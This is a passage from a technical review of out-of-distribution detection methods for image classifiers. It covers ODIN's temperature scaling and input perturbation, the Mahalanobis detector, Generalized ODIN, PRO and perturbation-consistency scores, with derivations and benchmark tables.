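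ODIN did better in a broader comparison, *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), which tested detectors on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. ODIN had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 pairs with standard settings, which were chosen without any unfamiliar images, and on 14 after tuning on unfamiliar images. This suggests that ODIN does not usually need such tuning to beat MSP, though the counts don't show how large its advantage was. The results of Lee and colleagues show that badly chosen settings can still make detection considerably worse.

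### The same step in the Mahalanobis detector

Lee and colleagues also borrowed the input step for a detector of their own, which measures distances between features and ignores the softmax. From the training images, they compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

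$$M(x)=\max_c\,-\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives deviations more weight in directions where the training features vary little. Before computing the final score, the detector changes the image to $\hat x=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x M(x))$. This step moves the features towards the nearest class mean, and softmax saturation cannot affect it. ODIN's step instead raises the predicted class's probability.

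The full detector repeats the calculation at several layers, with a separate step for each, and adds up the scores with learned weights. Lee and colleagues tested the parts separately on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images:

| Detector | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | 13.5 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 45.5 | 93.9 |
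| Mahalanobis, with input step | 7.7 | 98.3 |
| Mahalanobis, with several layers | 8.6 | 98.4 |
| Mahalanobis, with both | 3.6 | 99.1 |

The step greatly improved the single-layer version, but adding layers without the step helped almost as much. Lee and colleagues tuned the settings for both additions on 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images from the same pair of datasets. They report that the detector keeps its performance when they tune it on adversarial images instead. It does in many of their tests, but for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 on house numbers rose from 8.1% to 58.1%.

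### Generalized ODIN: choosing the step from familiar images

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, set out to remove the need for unfamiliar tuning images. They fix $T$ at 1000 for ordinary ODIN and choose the step size that gives familiar validation images the highest total score:

$$\varepsilon^{*}=\arg\max_{\varepsilon}\sum_{x\in D_{\mathrm{val}}}S(\tilde x_\varepsilon)$$

Here $\tilde x_\varepsilon$ is the image after a step of size $\varepsilon$, and $D_{\mathrm{val}}$ contains only familiar images, without their labels. The search covers six values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.0025 to 0.08. Hsu and colleagues argue that a step that greatly raises the scores of familiar images should be enough to separate them from unfamiliar ones. The rule cannot test this because it doesn't measure how much the step raises the scores of unfamiliar images.

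The rule gave uneven results with ordinary ODIN. It worked well on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 91.1% on shrunk Tiny ImageNet, compared with 76.4% for MSP. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the same test gave an AUROC of 90.1%, slightly below MSP's 91.5%. ODIN's FPR95 was 48.1% there, compared with 7.6% for the version that Lee and colleagues had tuned on unfamiliar images. Part of the reason may be that the smallest step size on the list is 0.0025, while Liang and colleagues had chosen 0.0014 or zero for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

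Their other change is to the classifier itself. Hsu and colleagues start from the fact that a softmax probability takes for granted that the image is familiar. Writing $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ for "the image is in-distribution",

$$p(y\mid d_{\mathrm{in}},x)=\frac{p(y,d_{\mathrm{in}}\mid x)}{p(d_{\mathrm{in}}\mid x)}$$

An unfamiliar image might have a probability of only 0.1 of being in-distribution, and 0.09 of being both in-distribution and a cat. The softmax would then give "cat" a probability of 0.09/0.1, or 90%, but a detector needs the joint probability, 0.09.

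Generalized ODIN builds each logit as a quotient, $f_k(x)=a_k(x)/b(x)$, and trains the network in the usual way. The network computes the divisor $b(x)$, a number between 0 and 1, from the features. In the most robust version, $a_k(x)$ is the cosine of the angle between the features and a learned vector for class $k$. The detector uses the largest $a_k$ alone as its score. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing forces $a_k$ and $b$ to behave like the two probabilities they are meant to represent, but the scores separated the benchmark images well. On CIFAR-10 against shrunk Tiny ImageNet, FPR95 was 4.2%, with no unfamiliar images used for tuning. The method requires training a new network, so it is not a post-hoc detector. On CIFAR-100, it also lowered the DenseNet's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.9%.

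Hsu and colleagues then separated new classes from new styles. They used DomainNet, a collection that shows the same 345 classes as photographs, sketches and quick drawings, and trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of about half the classes. All four detectors had to manage without unfamiliar tuning images. Their AUROC in percent was:

| Images to detect | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Generalized ODIN |
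|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1 | 69.9 | 53.6 | 69.8 |
| Sketches of known classes | 75.5 | 80.7 | 59.5 | 84.5 |
| Quick drawings of known classes | 78.8 | 96.4 | 67.4 | 96.9 |
| Quick drawings of new classes | 80.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 | 97.4 |

Both versions of ODIN improved on MSP when the style changed but did worse than MSP when only the classes changed. A sketch of a known class is still in-distribution, so the gains in the middle rows come from detecting style. The designers of full-spectrum tests suspected that many detectors do this.

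### What an "ODIN" row in a table contains

Later papers often use ODIN as a baseline, but with settings different enough to change the method. In their ImageNet experiments for GradNorm, Huang and colleagues found that the input perturbation did not improve detection, so they set $\varepsilon=0$, with $T=1000$. Their ODIN had an average AUROC of 82.6%, against 79.3% for MSP, and without the perturbation, the whole difference comes from temperature. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used $\varepsilon=0.004$, the largest value in the original search and almost three times the usual choice for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

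Other evidence on ImageNet is mixed. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) tests several networks, temperatures and step sizes on ImageNet-O, a set of pictures from outside ImageNet-1K's classes. The highest AUROC, 82.2%, came with a step of 0.0024, but the lowest FPR95, 76.9%, came with no step. These results come from different networks, so they do not isolate the effect of the step.

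OpenOOD's search for ODIN tries step sizes of 0.0014 and 0.0028 but not zero, so an ODIN score from that search always includes a step, even on ImageNet, where Huang and colleagues left it out. Zhang and colleagues keep the settings that give the best AUROC on the validation images, some of which are unfamiliar. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same validation sets to choose settings for the detectors it compares.

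Software defaults vary even more. The `odin` function in the Python library `detectors` defaults to a temperature of 1000 and a step of zero, so it computes no gradient unless the user sets a nonzero step. The default step in `pytorch-ood` is 0.05, more than twelve times the largest value that Liang and colleagues tried, though the size of the change also depends on how the user has scaled the pixel values.

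## Why familiar inputs respond more strongly to a confidence-raising step

ODIN's step improves detection only if familiar images gain more from it than unfamiliar ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* shows that a small step raises the log-confidence in proportion to the L1 norm of its gradient with respect to the input. The paper also reports that this norm is larger for familiar images, even compared with unfamiliar images of equal confidence. Familiar images therefore gain more, provided the step is small enough for the calculation to hold.

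### The gain from a small step

In the linear approximation, each pixel contributes its derivative times its change. ODIN's change is $\varepsilon$ times the derivative's sign, so each contribution is $\varepsilon$ times the derivative's absolute value. Therefore

$$\log p_{\hat y}(\tilde x;T)\approx\log p_{\hat y}(x;T)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x\log p_{\hat y}(x;T)\rVert_1$$

If an image had three pixels with derivatives 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the step would raise the log-confidence by $0.8\,\varepsilon$.

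Let $g(x)$ be the top logit minus the mean of all the logits, by which ODIN without the step ranks images at a high temperature. The log-confidence is then about $-\log K+g(x)/T$ and its gradient about $\nabla_x g/T$, so with the step, ODIN ranks images approximately by

$$g(x)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x g(x)\rVert_1$$

Suppose a familiar image has a gap $g$ of 5.0 and a gradient norm of 400, and an unfamiliar one has a gap of 5.2 and a norm of 200. Without the step, the unfamiliar image ranks higher. With $\varepsilon=0.0014$, adding $\varepsilon$ times the norm to each gap gives 5.56 for the familiar image and 5.48 for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar image correctly ranks higher. If the unfamiliar image had started at 6.0, it would still rank higher after the step. A small step can only reorder images whose scores were already close, so its effect on the ranking depends on which of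 those images have larger gradient norms.

Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove a general version of this. Let a score change from $s(x)$ to approximately $s(x)+\varepsilon\,r(x)$, and let $M$ be a random familiar image's original score minus a random unfamiliar image's. If the scores are distributed smoothly enough, then

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{AUROC}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0}=p_M(0)\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_{\mathrm{in}})-r(x_{\mathrm{out}})\;\big|\;M=0\big]$$

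The factor $p_M(0)$ is the density of tied pairs, and the expectation is the average difference in response among them. For ODIN at a high temperature, $s$ is $g$ and $r$ is the gradient norm. Because the expectation covers only tied pairs, a larger average norm over all familiar images is not enough.

The distinction showed up in an experiment on a different score, in which Wang and Xiao moved images' features slightly away from the nearest class centre. They did 15 runs over five combinations of network and dataset. In 14 of the runs, the response difference among the closest 5% of pairs had the same sign as the change in AUROC. The average over all pairs had the wrong sign on all three datasets to which they transferred the step size. The changes in AUROC were tiny, averaging at most about 0.2 points in any of the five combinations.

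Their main experiment moved features towards familiar regions, which is closer to what ODIN does. It kept the best score along each path, so no image's score could fall. On held-out ImageNet-1K data, AUROC rose from 71.8% to 72.9%. With the same settings, AUROC fell from 89.4% to 88.0% on CIFAR-10, and by about half a point on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. The closest class didn't change along any of the 20,205 paths they checked, so AUROC fell purely because unfamiliar images' scores rose too much.

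Wang and Xiao also prove that any such adjustment that reverses the order of even one pair of inputs will lower AUROC for some distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Whether familiar images respond more strongly therefore depends on the particular network and datasets.

### Gradient norms at equal confidence

Liang and colleagues measured the norm on networks trained on CIFAR-10. On the DenseNet at $T=1000$, CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger norms than most of the unfamiliar images. They then compared images with the same softmax score, which is what matters for ranking. The CIFAR-10 images again tended to have larger norms, at both $T=1000$ and $T=1$.

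The step sizes that they chose by tuning give an indirect view of how much this varies. The table lists them for the DenseNet, including a version trained on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes (CIFAR-80) and tested on the other 20 (CIFAR-20):

| Unfamiliar images | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-80 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 0.0014 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
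| LSUN, cropped | 0 | 0.0036 | 0.0038 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.0018 |
| iSUN | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0014 | 0.0026 | 0.0028 |
| CIFAR-20 | – | 0.0002 | – |

Cropped LSUN is the exception. With the CIFAR-10 network, the step tuned on the other datasets raised its FPR95 from 8.1% to 13.8%, so near the threshold the unfamiliar images must have gained more than the familiar ones. But with the CIFAR-100 network, the step that worked best on the same images was the largest in the table. Whether familiar images respond more strongly therefore depends on the network and on the unfamiliar images they are compared with, not on either dataset alone.

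CIFAR-20 is the only near-OOD set in the table, and its tuned step was the smallest nonzero value that Liang and colleagues searched. Its tuned temperature was 1, which leaves ODIN almost identical to MSP. The same paper's Wide ResNets are less informative on this point, because the tuned steps were very small for nearly every dataset when the training set was CIFAR-80.

Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test on new classes in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*. They used a small convolutional network trained on 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet and treated the other 180 as unfamiliar. For each image, they took a gradient step and tried the change in the largest logit as a detection score. They tested both steps that raise the logits and steps that lower them.

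The best version, a lowering step, had an AUROC of 81%, compared with 83% for the largest logit of the unaltered image. Familiar and unfamiliar images responded differently overall, but when Enevoldsen and colleagues compared images with the same original logit, the average responses of the two groups were nearly the same. They report similar behaviour for the other combinations of step and objective, and found that ODIN's own step did not improve on MSP.

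This contradicts the measurement in the ODIN paper, at least for new classes in the same style of photograph. The tests differ, though. The best step in the newer study was 0.051, far larger than ODIN's usual 0.0014, and the response was a change in a logit, not in a softmax probability. The newer study also covers only one dataset and one type of network. But it is the only one of the two that compares familiar and near-OOD images at equal scores, and there the response added almost no information beyond the logit.

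### When the step is too large

At a high temperature, the softmax adds almost no curvature, so in a ReLU network the gain predicted from the gradient is nearly exact until the altered image crosses into another linear region. There, the gradient at the original image no longer describes how the network responds to changes in the input.

Liang and colleagues found that detection got worse when $\varepsilon$ was large, and suggest that the second and higher terms of the expansion had become significant. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that large raising steps lifted the median image's top logit above the 99th percentile of the original scores, for familiar and unfamiliar images alike, while the ranking changed comparatively little. Of the three raising objectives they tried, log-confidence, which ODIN uses, damaged the ranking most. With very large steps, the images became visibly noisy and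 the ranking became random.

Hsu and colleagues pick the $\varepsilon$ that gives familiar images the highest total score. To first order, that total keeps rising with $\varepsilon$, so it can peak inside the search range only where the linear approximation has already failed. They mention the risk of overshooting and suggest halving the chosen step. A step selected this way may still help, but the first-order argument no longer explains why.

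### Why a large logit gap forces a large response

None of this explains why familiar images should have larger gradients in the first place. The following derivation, which is made here and not taken from the ODIN paper, gives a partial reason. It starts with a ReLU network that has no biases, meaning no constants added inside its layers. Doubling the image then doubles every logit. Within a region the logits are $f(x)=Vx$ with nothing added, and the gap $g$ is also a weighted sum of the pixel values, with its gradient as the weights:

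$$g(x)=\nabla_x g\cdot x=\sum_i\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\,x_i$$

No term in this sum can exceed the size of the derivative times the largest pixel value in the image, $\lVert x\rVert_\infty$. Hence

$$\lVert\nabla_x g(x)\rVert_1\;\ge\;\frac{g(x)}{\lVert x\rVert_\infty}$$

A large gap therefore requires a large gradient. For the made-up images used earlier, with logits (8, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0), the gaps are 5.33 and 1. If the largest pixel value is 1, the gradient norms must be at least 5.33 and 1. Familiar images tend to have larger gaps, so their guaranteed minimum response to the step is larger too. This argument applies at high temperatures, but at $T=1$ softmax saturation shrinks the gradient for these confident images.

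However, two images with equal gaps and equal largest pixel values have the same bound, and those are the pairs the step has to separate. If every norm were exactly proportional to the gap, the step would multiply all the gaps by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. Any benefit must come from how far the actual norm exceeds the bound.

The same gap can come with different gradient norms. For example, in a two-pixel image with values 1 and 0.5, a gradient of (3, −2) gives a gap of $3-1=2$ and an L1 norm of 5, while a gradient of (1.5, 1) also gives a gap of 2 but a norm of only 2.5. With the first gradient, the second pixel counts against the predicted class, so the step can widen the gap by darkening it. For ODIN's measurement at equal confidence to hold, familiar images would need more evidence both for and against the predicted class, with the same net total, but the derivation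 doesn't require this.

Biases weaken the bound further because they add to the gap a constant $b(x)$ that depends on the region. Then $g(x)=\nabla_x g\cdot x+b(x)$, and the lower limit becomes $(g(x)-b(x))/\lVert x\rVert_\infty$. If the constant makes up most of the gap, the bound guarantees very little. Batch normalisation, which DenseNets and Wide ResNets use, has the same effect at test time because it rescales and shifts features by stored amounts. Some other normalisation layers compute their scale from the image. If this makes the logits independent of the image's overall scale, $\nabla_x g\cdot x$ is zero and the argument gives no lower limit.

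Unfamiliar inputs can also have large gaps. Tajwar and colleagues built a two-dimensional example in which every unfamiliar point lies further from the decision boundary than any familiar point. A linear classifier is more confident about these points than about the familiar ones, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%. If there were two classes, ODIN's step could not fix this, because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere and the step would add the same amount to every gap.

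### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, as described by Enevoldsen and colleagues, is that scores such as the largest logit detect new classes through the absence of familiar features, not through the presence of new ones. A logit is a weighted sum of the features $h$. Many features respond when a certain pattern, such as a wheel or fur, is present and stay near zero otherwise. An object of a new class has fewer of the patterns the network uses to recognize any known class, so it activates fewer of the features with positive weights, and all the logits stay low.

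Several observations support this:

- In a DenseNet trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes activate about ten features above a strength of 1, while images of the other four classes activate about six.
- Blurring the main object in a photograph reveals which features depend on it. In a network trained on eight classes of PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, almost all the variation in the top logit among images of unseen classes came from features that the object normally switches on and that count in the class's favour.
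- Blurring familiar objects makes them look unfamiliar. In the same network, it cut the AUROC for telling known classes from unseen ones from 67% to 54%.
- Training on 80 extra CIFAR-100 classes raised the AUROC for ten known classes against ten unseen ones from 76% to 89%, although the score still used only the logits of the ten known classes. A wider range of features apparently made the missing ones easier to notice.

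*COSTARR* (2025) gives another reason why new features go unnoticed. The last layer multiplies each feature by a class weight before adding it to the logit, so a feature with a weight near zero has almost no effect, however strongly the image activates it. *COSTARR* calls this attenuation and argues that a detector should use the features from both before and after attenuation.

These observations concern logits, not gradients, but the hypothesis extends naturally to ODIN's step. A ReLU unit that is off passes on no gradient. If an unfamiliar image activates fewer of the features that support its predicted class, a small change in the pixels can act through fewer units to raise that class's logit. The image would then have both a smaller gap and a smaller response. Like the bound, this would explain a difference on average, but it gives no clear prediction for two images whose logits are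 equal.

### Unfamiliar classes that share features with known ones

Suppose a network trained on hundreds of bird species is given an image of a new one. The bird's beak and feathers activate familiar features, which produce a large logit gap. The homogeneity argument implies that a large gap leads to a large response to the step, and under the familiarity hypothesis the step can produce that response through the familiar features. Both accounts predict that ODIN will raise the new bird's score about as much as a known bird's.

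Two results fit this explanation. Liang and colleagues compared an apple, a known class in CIFAR-80, with a red pepper from the held-out classes. The DenseNet gave the two images very similar logits, with the second and third choices close behind the first in both cases. When Hsu and colleagues tested on DomainNet, ODIN did worse than MSP on photographs of new classes and better on drawings, though ODIN also changes the temperature as well as adding the step.

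Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, use the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a network confidently mistakes a new category for a similar one that it knows. They trained a ResNet-50 on 745 bird species and scored images by the largest logit, without a confidence-raising step. AUROC was only 68% for the new species most closely related to the known ones, and it generally improved for species further from them in the biological classification.

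Plants and fungi were an exception. They were harder to detect than non-bird animals, even though they are more distantly related to birds. Lang and colleagues suggest that the network had often seen plants behind the birds in its training photographs. If so, plants had become familiar features, and the familiarity hypothesis would predict the difficulty that biological distance doesn't account for.

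The two accounts differ on inputs that have a large gap but no familiar content, such as the distant points of Tajwar and colleagues. The familiarity hypothesis doesn't explain their high scores. The algebra explains them for a network without biases, where multiplying an image by two doubles its gap and leaves its gradient unchanged. An unfamiliar image could therefore reach a high score through contrast alone, and it would then respond less to the step than a familiar image with the same score and ordinary contrast. ODIN's step might help in that case, which is consistent with its better results on images that differ in style.

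When the last-layer features of near-OOD images overlap with those of familiar images, only the earlier layers might still help tell them apart. Li and colleagues tested a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks on images of dogs, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 54% because it relies on the overlapping features. MSP cannot separate two images with identical features either, because their logits are also identical. Their input gradients can still differ, since these depend on which units are active in every layer between the pixels and the features.

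Images of new classes may differ little from familiar ones in a network's early layers. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* recorded the strongest activation in each layer and found that images of new classes produced patterns similar to those of familiar test images until the later layers. House numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 network, however, already produced different activations in the early layers.

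## Lowering confidence, and testing whether a prediction survives mild changes

ODIN's step raises the network's confidence on every image, including unfamiliar ones on which it is already too confident. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection (PRO), which instead searches near an image for the lowest confidence it can find, assuming that unfamiliar images lose more confidence than familiar ones. Other methods use no gradients. They apply mild changes such as noise, blur or a small rotation, and check whether the prediction stays the same.

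### The PRO algorithm

PRO starts from a detection score $g$ that is higher for familiar images, such as MSP. The quantity it aims for is the lowest score within a small distance of the image:

$$g^{*}(x)=\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} g(x+\delta)$$

Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a deep network, so PRO approximates it:

1. Compute the score of the current image and record it.
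2. Move every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score, $x_{t+1}=x_t-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x g(x_t)\big)$.
3. After $K$ such moves, return the lowest of the $K+1$ recorded scores.

The record includes the original image's score, so PRO can never raise a score. This matters because a large step can overshoot. Chen and colleagues found that one large step against the gradient raised the scores of many unfamiliar images. The algorithm doesn't limit the total movement to $\varepsilon$, so $K$ steps can change a pixel value by up to $K\varepsilon$. Their search allows up to seven steps, which require up to eight forward passes and seven backward passes, while ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

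Chen and colleagues test four versions. PRO-MSP lowers the top probability at temperature 1, and PRO-MSP-T does the same at a different temperature. PRO-ENT uses the negative entropy of the class probabilities, and PRO-GEN uses generalized entropy, a variant with two extra settings. The team chooses the settings using OpenOOD's validation images.

### The argument from adversarial training

Chen and colleagues expect PRO to work best on networks that withstand perturbations. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the most damaging small perturbation of each training image. Suppose it brings the average worst-case loss on familiar images below some number $\mathcal{E}$:

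$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{in}}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(x+\delta,y)\Big]<\mathcal{E}$$

The loss is $-\log p_y$, and the top probability is at least $p_y$. Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of an exponential to the exponential of an average, then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{in}}\Big[\min_{\delta}\max_k p_k(x+\delta)\Big]>e^{-\mathcal{E}}$$

If $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.5, familiar images keep an average top probability above 60% even after the worst perturbation. The result doesn't guarantee a minimum for unfamiliar images, because training did nothing to keep the model's confidence in them steady. But it doesn't prove that this confidence will fall either, since an unfamiliar image that closely resembles a training class could be just as stable.

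The experiments also test this argument only indirectly. Chen and colleagues took most of their robust networks from a public list of models that perform well under common corruptions such as noise and blur, which isn't the same as being adversarially trained.

### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

The first test used a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10. Each entry gives FPR95, then AUROC, in percent. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an image's features are from those of stored training images.

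| Unfamiliar images | MSP | ODIN | Nearest neighbours | PRO-MSP | PRO-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 53.1 / 87.2 | 77.0 / 82.2 | 37.6 / 89.7 | 38.2 / 88.2 | 37.4 / 89.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 43.3 / 88.9 | 75.4 / 83.6 | 30.4 / 91.6 | 32.2 / 90.0 | 30.4 / 91.9 |
| MNIST | 23.6 / 92.6 | 23.8 / 95.2 | 20.1 / 94.3 | 28.7 / 91.0 | 24.1 / 92.9 |
| SVHN | 25.8 / 91.5 | 68.6 / 84.6 | 22.6 / 92.7 | 22.3 / 92.4 | 19.2 / 94.4 |
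| Textures | 35.0 / 89.9 | 67.7 / 86.9 | 24.1 / 93.2 | 32.9 / 89.1 | 34.9 / 90.3 |
| Places365 | 42.5 / 88.9 | 70.3 / 85.1 | 30.4 / 91.8 | 33.9 / 89.7 | 31.7 / 91.7 |

On the two near-OOD sets, PRO-GEN roughly matched the nearest-neighbour detector without storing any training data. It beat MSP on CIFAR-100 by about 16 points of FPR95 but only two of AUROC. The tests follow OpenOOD's protocol. If they also use version 1.5's definition of FPR95, the threshold depends on the most confident unfamiliar images, whose scores PRO is meant to lower.

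Chen and colleagues attribute ODIN's poor results to its step, which they say gives near-OOD images more false confidence, while familiar images that already have high confidence can hardly gain any. But temperature may explain part of the poor results. The energy score, a smoothed version of the largest logit, uses no step, yet its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 66.6%, also worse than MSP's.

PRO had its largest advantage over other methods on a robust network trained with Learning Rate Rewinding. PRO-GEN's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 29.6% with that network, compared with 44.9% for MSP and 45.5% for nearest neighbours. But on three other robust networks, MSP was already about as good, with 27.8%, 31.6% and 29.7%, compared with 29.6%, 33.9% and 29.4% for PRO-GEN. A network's robustness therefore doesn't guarantee that PRO will improve on MSP.

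Real adversarial training can also make detection harder. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors, not including PRO, on 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they had been trained on ImageNet. Most of the networks less accurate than the standard one were adversarially trained, and among these less accurate networks, lower accuracy went with lower average AUROC.

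With more classes, PRO's advantage nearly disappears. On an ordinary CIFAR-100 network, generalized entropy alone averaged a near-OOD AUROC of 81.3%, and PRO-GEN averaged 81.4%. On ImageNet, PRO-MSP raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 76.9% and its far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 85.5%, while PRO-GEN did slightly worse than generalized entropy alone on both measures. Chen and colleagues applied the same small perturbation to networks with different numbers of classes and found that familiar images lost more confidence as the number of classes grew, which weakens PRO's premise.

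On ImageNet, ODIN still detected far-OOD images better than PRO-MSP, with an AUROC of 89.5% against 85.5%. According to the paper's appendix text, ODIN did worse than MSP on far-OOD data for every ImageNet network, but in the paper's table ODIN has the higher AUROC on three of the four.

### How raising and lowering confidence can both help

*ODIN*'s premise is that a step up raises familiar images more, and PRO's is that a step down lowers unfamiliar images more. These can both be true because they usually refer to different quantities. Take the two made-up images from earlier, a familiar image A with logits (8, 0, 0) and an unfamiliar image B with logits (2, 1, 0), and suppose that a step changes the top logit of each by 1. At temperature 1, the top probabilities are:

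| Image | Step down | No step | Step up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | 99.82% | 99.93% | 99.98% |
| B, unfamiliar | 42.2% | 66.5% | 84.4% |

The logits of both images change by the same amount, but B's probability changes far more in either direction. A can't gain much because it is already close to 100%, and softmax saturation also keeps it from losing much. A step that raises confidence narrows the gap between the two images from 33 points to 16, while a step that lowers confidence widens it to 58. PRO's premise therefore holds partly because familiar images start with higher confidence.

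A temperature of 1000 removes the saturation, and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* reports larger gradients for familiar images at that temperature. At temperature 1, the same network can instead produce larger gradients for unfamiliar images.

As with ODIN, though, the step has to correct the order of some pairs of images, not just widen the gap. Suppose an unfamiliar image has logits (5, 0, 0) and a familiar one has (4.5, 0, 0), so the unfamiliar image wrongly gets the higher top probability, 98.7% against 97.8%. If a step changes the unfamiliar image's top logit by 2 and the familiar image's by 0.5, stepping down gives 90.9% and 96.5%, which corrects the order, while stepping up gives 99.8% and 98.7%, which doesn't. If the familiar image's logit changed more, only stepping up could correct the order.

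This is true in general for small steps. To first order, a step up and a step down of the same size change a score by equal and opposite amounts, so for one network, one score and one collection of images, they can't both improve the ranking. Larger steps add a curvature term that has the same sign in both directions:

$$g(x\pm\delta)\approx g(x)\pm\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x g\rVert_1+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

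Here $\delta$ is the step up and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score. Two images with equal scores can end up in the right order after either step only if $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ is larger for the familiar image, by enough to outweigh the difference in their gradients. Chen and colleagues plotted the MSP surface around four familiar and four unfamiliar images and found it smoother around the familiar ones. However, they used random directions, and the surface can look quite different along the gradient.

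Which direction works better seems to depend on the unfamiliar images. In the CIFAR-10 results, ODIN raised MSP's AUROC on MNIST digits and PRO-MSP lowered it, while the opposite happened on CIFAR-100 photographs. Liang and colleagues also measured their gradients mostly on far-OOD data.

Two findings still fit poorly with this account. Liang and colleagues found that, among images classified with equal confidence, familiar ones had larger gradients even at temperature 1, where PRO-MSP relies on the opposite. PRO-MSP-T used a temperature of 1000 on CIFAR-10 and still reached an AUROC of 88.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 82.2% for ODIN. These results don't contradict each other outright, because the two papers used different networks and PRO's repeated steps can move an image beyond the range where the first gradient is informative. When Enevoldsen and colleagues tried both directions on new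 classes, neither improved detection over the original logit.

Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, chose ODIN settings that made the softmax score no better than chance at detecting unfamiliar images. Their version, ODIN-low, uses a temperature of 2 and a very large step of 0.2. "Low" refers to the softmax score's performance, and the method doesn't search for low confidence as PRO does. After the perturbation, subset scanning looks for groups of units whose activations differ most from those on familiar images.

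For a network trained on close-up skin images, this combination detected pictures from a different collection procedure with an AUROC of 91.0%, compared with 74.4% for MSP. On two skin conditions absent from training, it reached only 47.6% and 40.4%, while MSP reached 80.9% and 73.2%. The large perturbation improved detection of the differently collected pictures but made detection of the new conditions worse than chance.

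### Mild random and natural changes

A gradient step is chosen to change the score as much as possible. Noise, blur and flips instead test whether a prediction is stable under changes that a photograph might undergo anyway and that shouldn't alter its label. These tests also don't require access to the network's derivatives.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) reported an early positive result in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*. They flipped, blurred and recoloured each image, then trained a small network on the resulting logits to predict whether the original classification was wrong. On STL-10, a set of object photographs in ten classes, this method detected errors with an AUROC of 84.6%, compared with 80.7% for MSP. Measuring only how much the class probabilities changed after one transformation gave at most 80.9%, about the same as MSP, so the gain required the trained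 network and several versions of each image.

The same approach raised the AUROC for new classes from 71.5% to 76.2%, averaged over ten choices of two held-out STL-10 classes. But this test also counted misclassified familiar images as novel. The classifiers were right on only about 57% of familiar images, so their errors made up a large part of the "novel" group. *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2020), a substantial revision of the work, presents the task as detecting errors.

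Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ask whether such checks provide information that the original output does not. They apply six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same. Confidence deviation is the average absolute change in the top probability. The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus confidence deviation. If five of the six changes preserve the label and the top probability moves by 0.10 on average, the score is $(0.833+0.90)/2=0.867$.

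### What a flipped label implies

Let $\gamma$ be the logit margin, meaning the gap between the largest logit and the second largest, and let $\Delta$ be the logit displacement, the list of changes in all the logits when the image changes. Kalita and Singh prove that the predicted class can flip only if

$$\gamma\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$$

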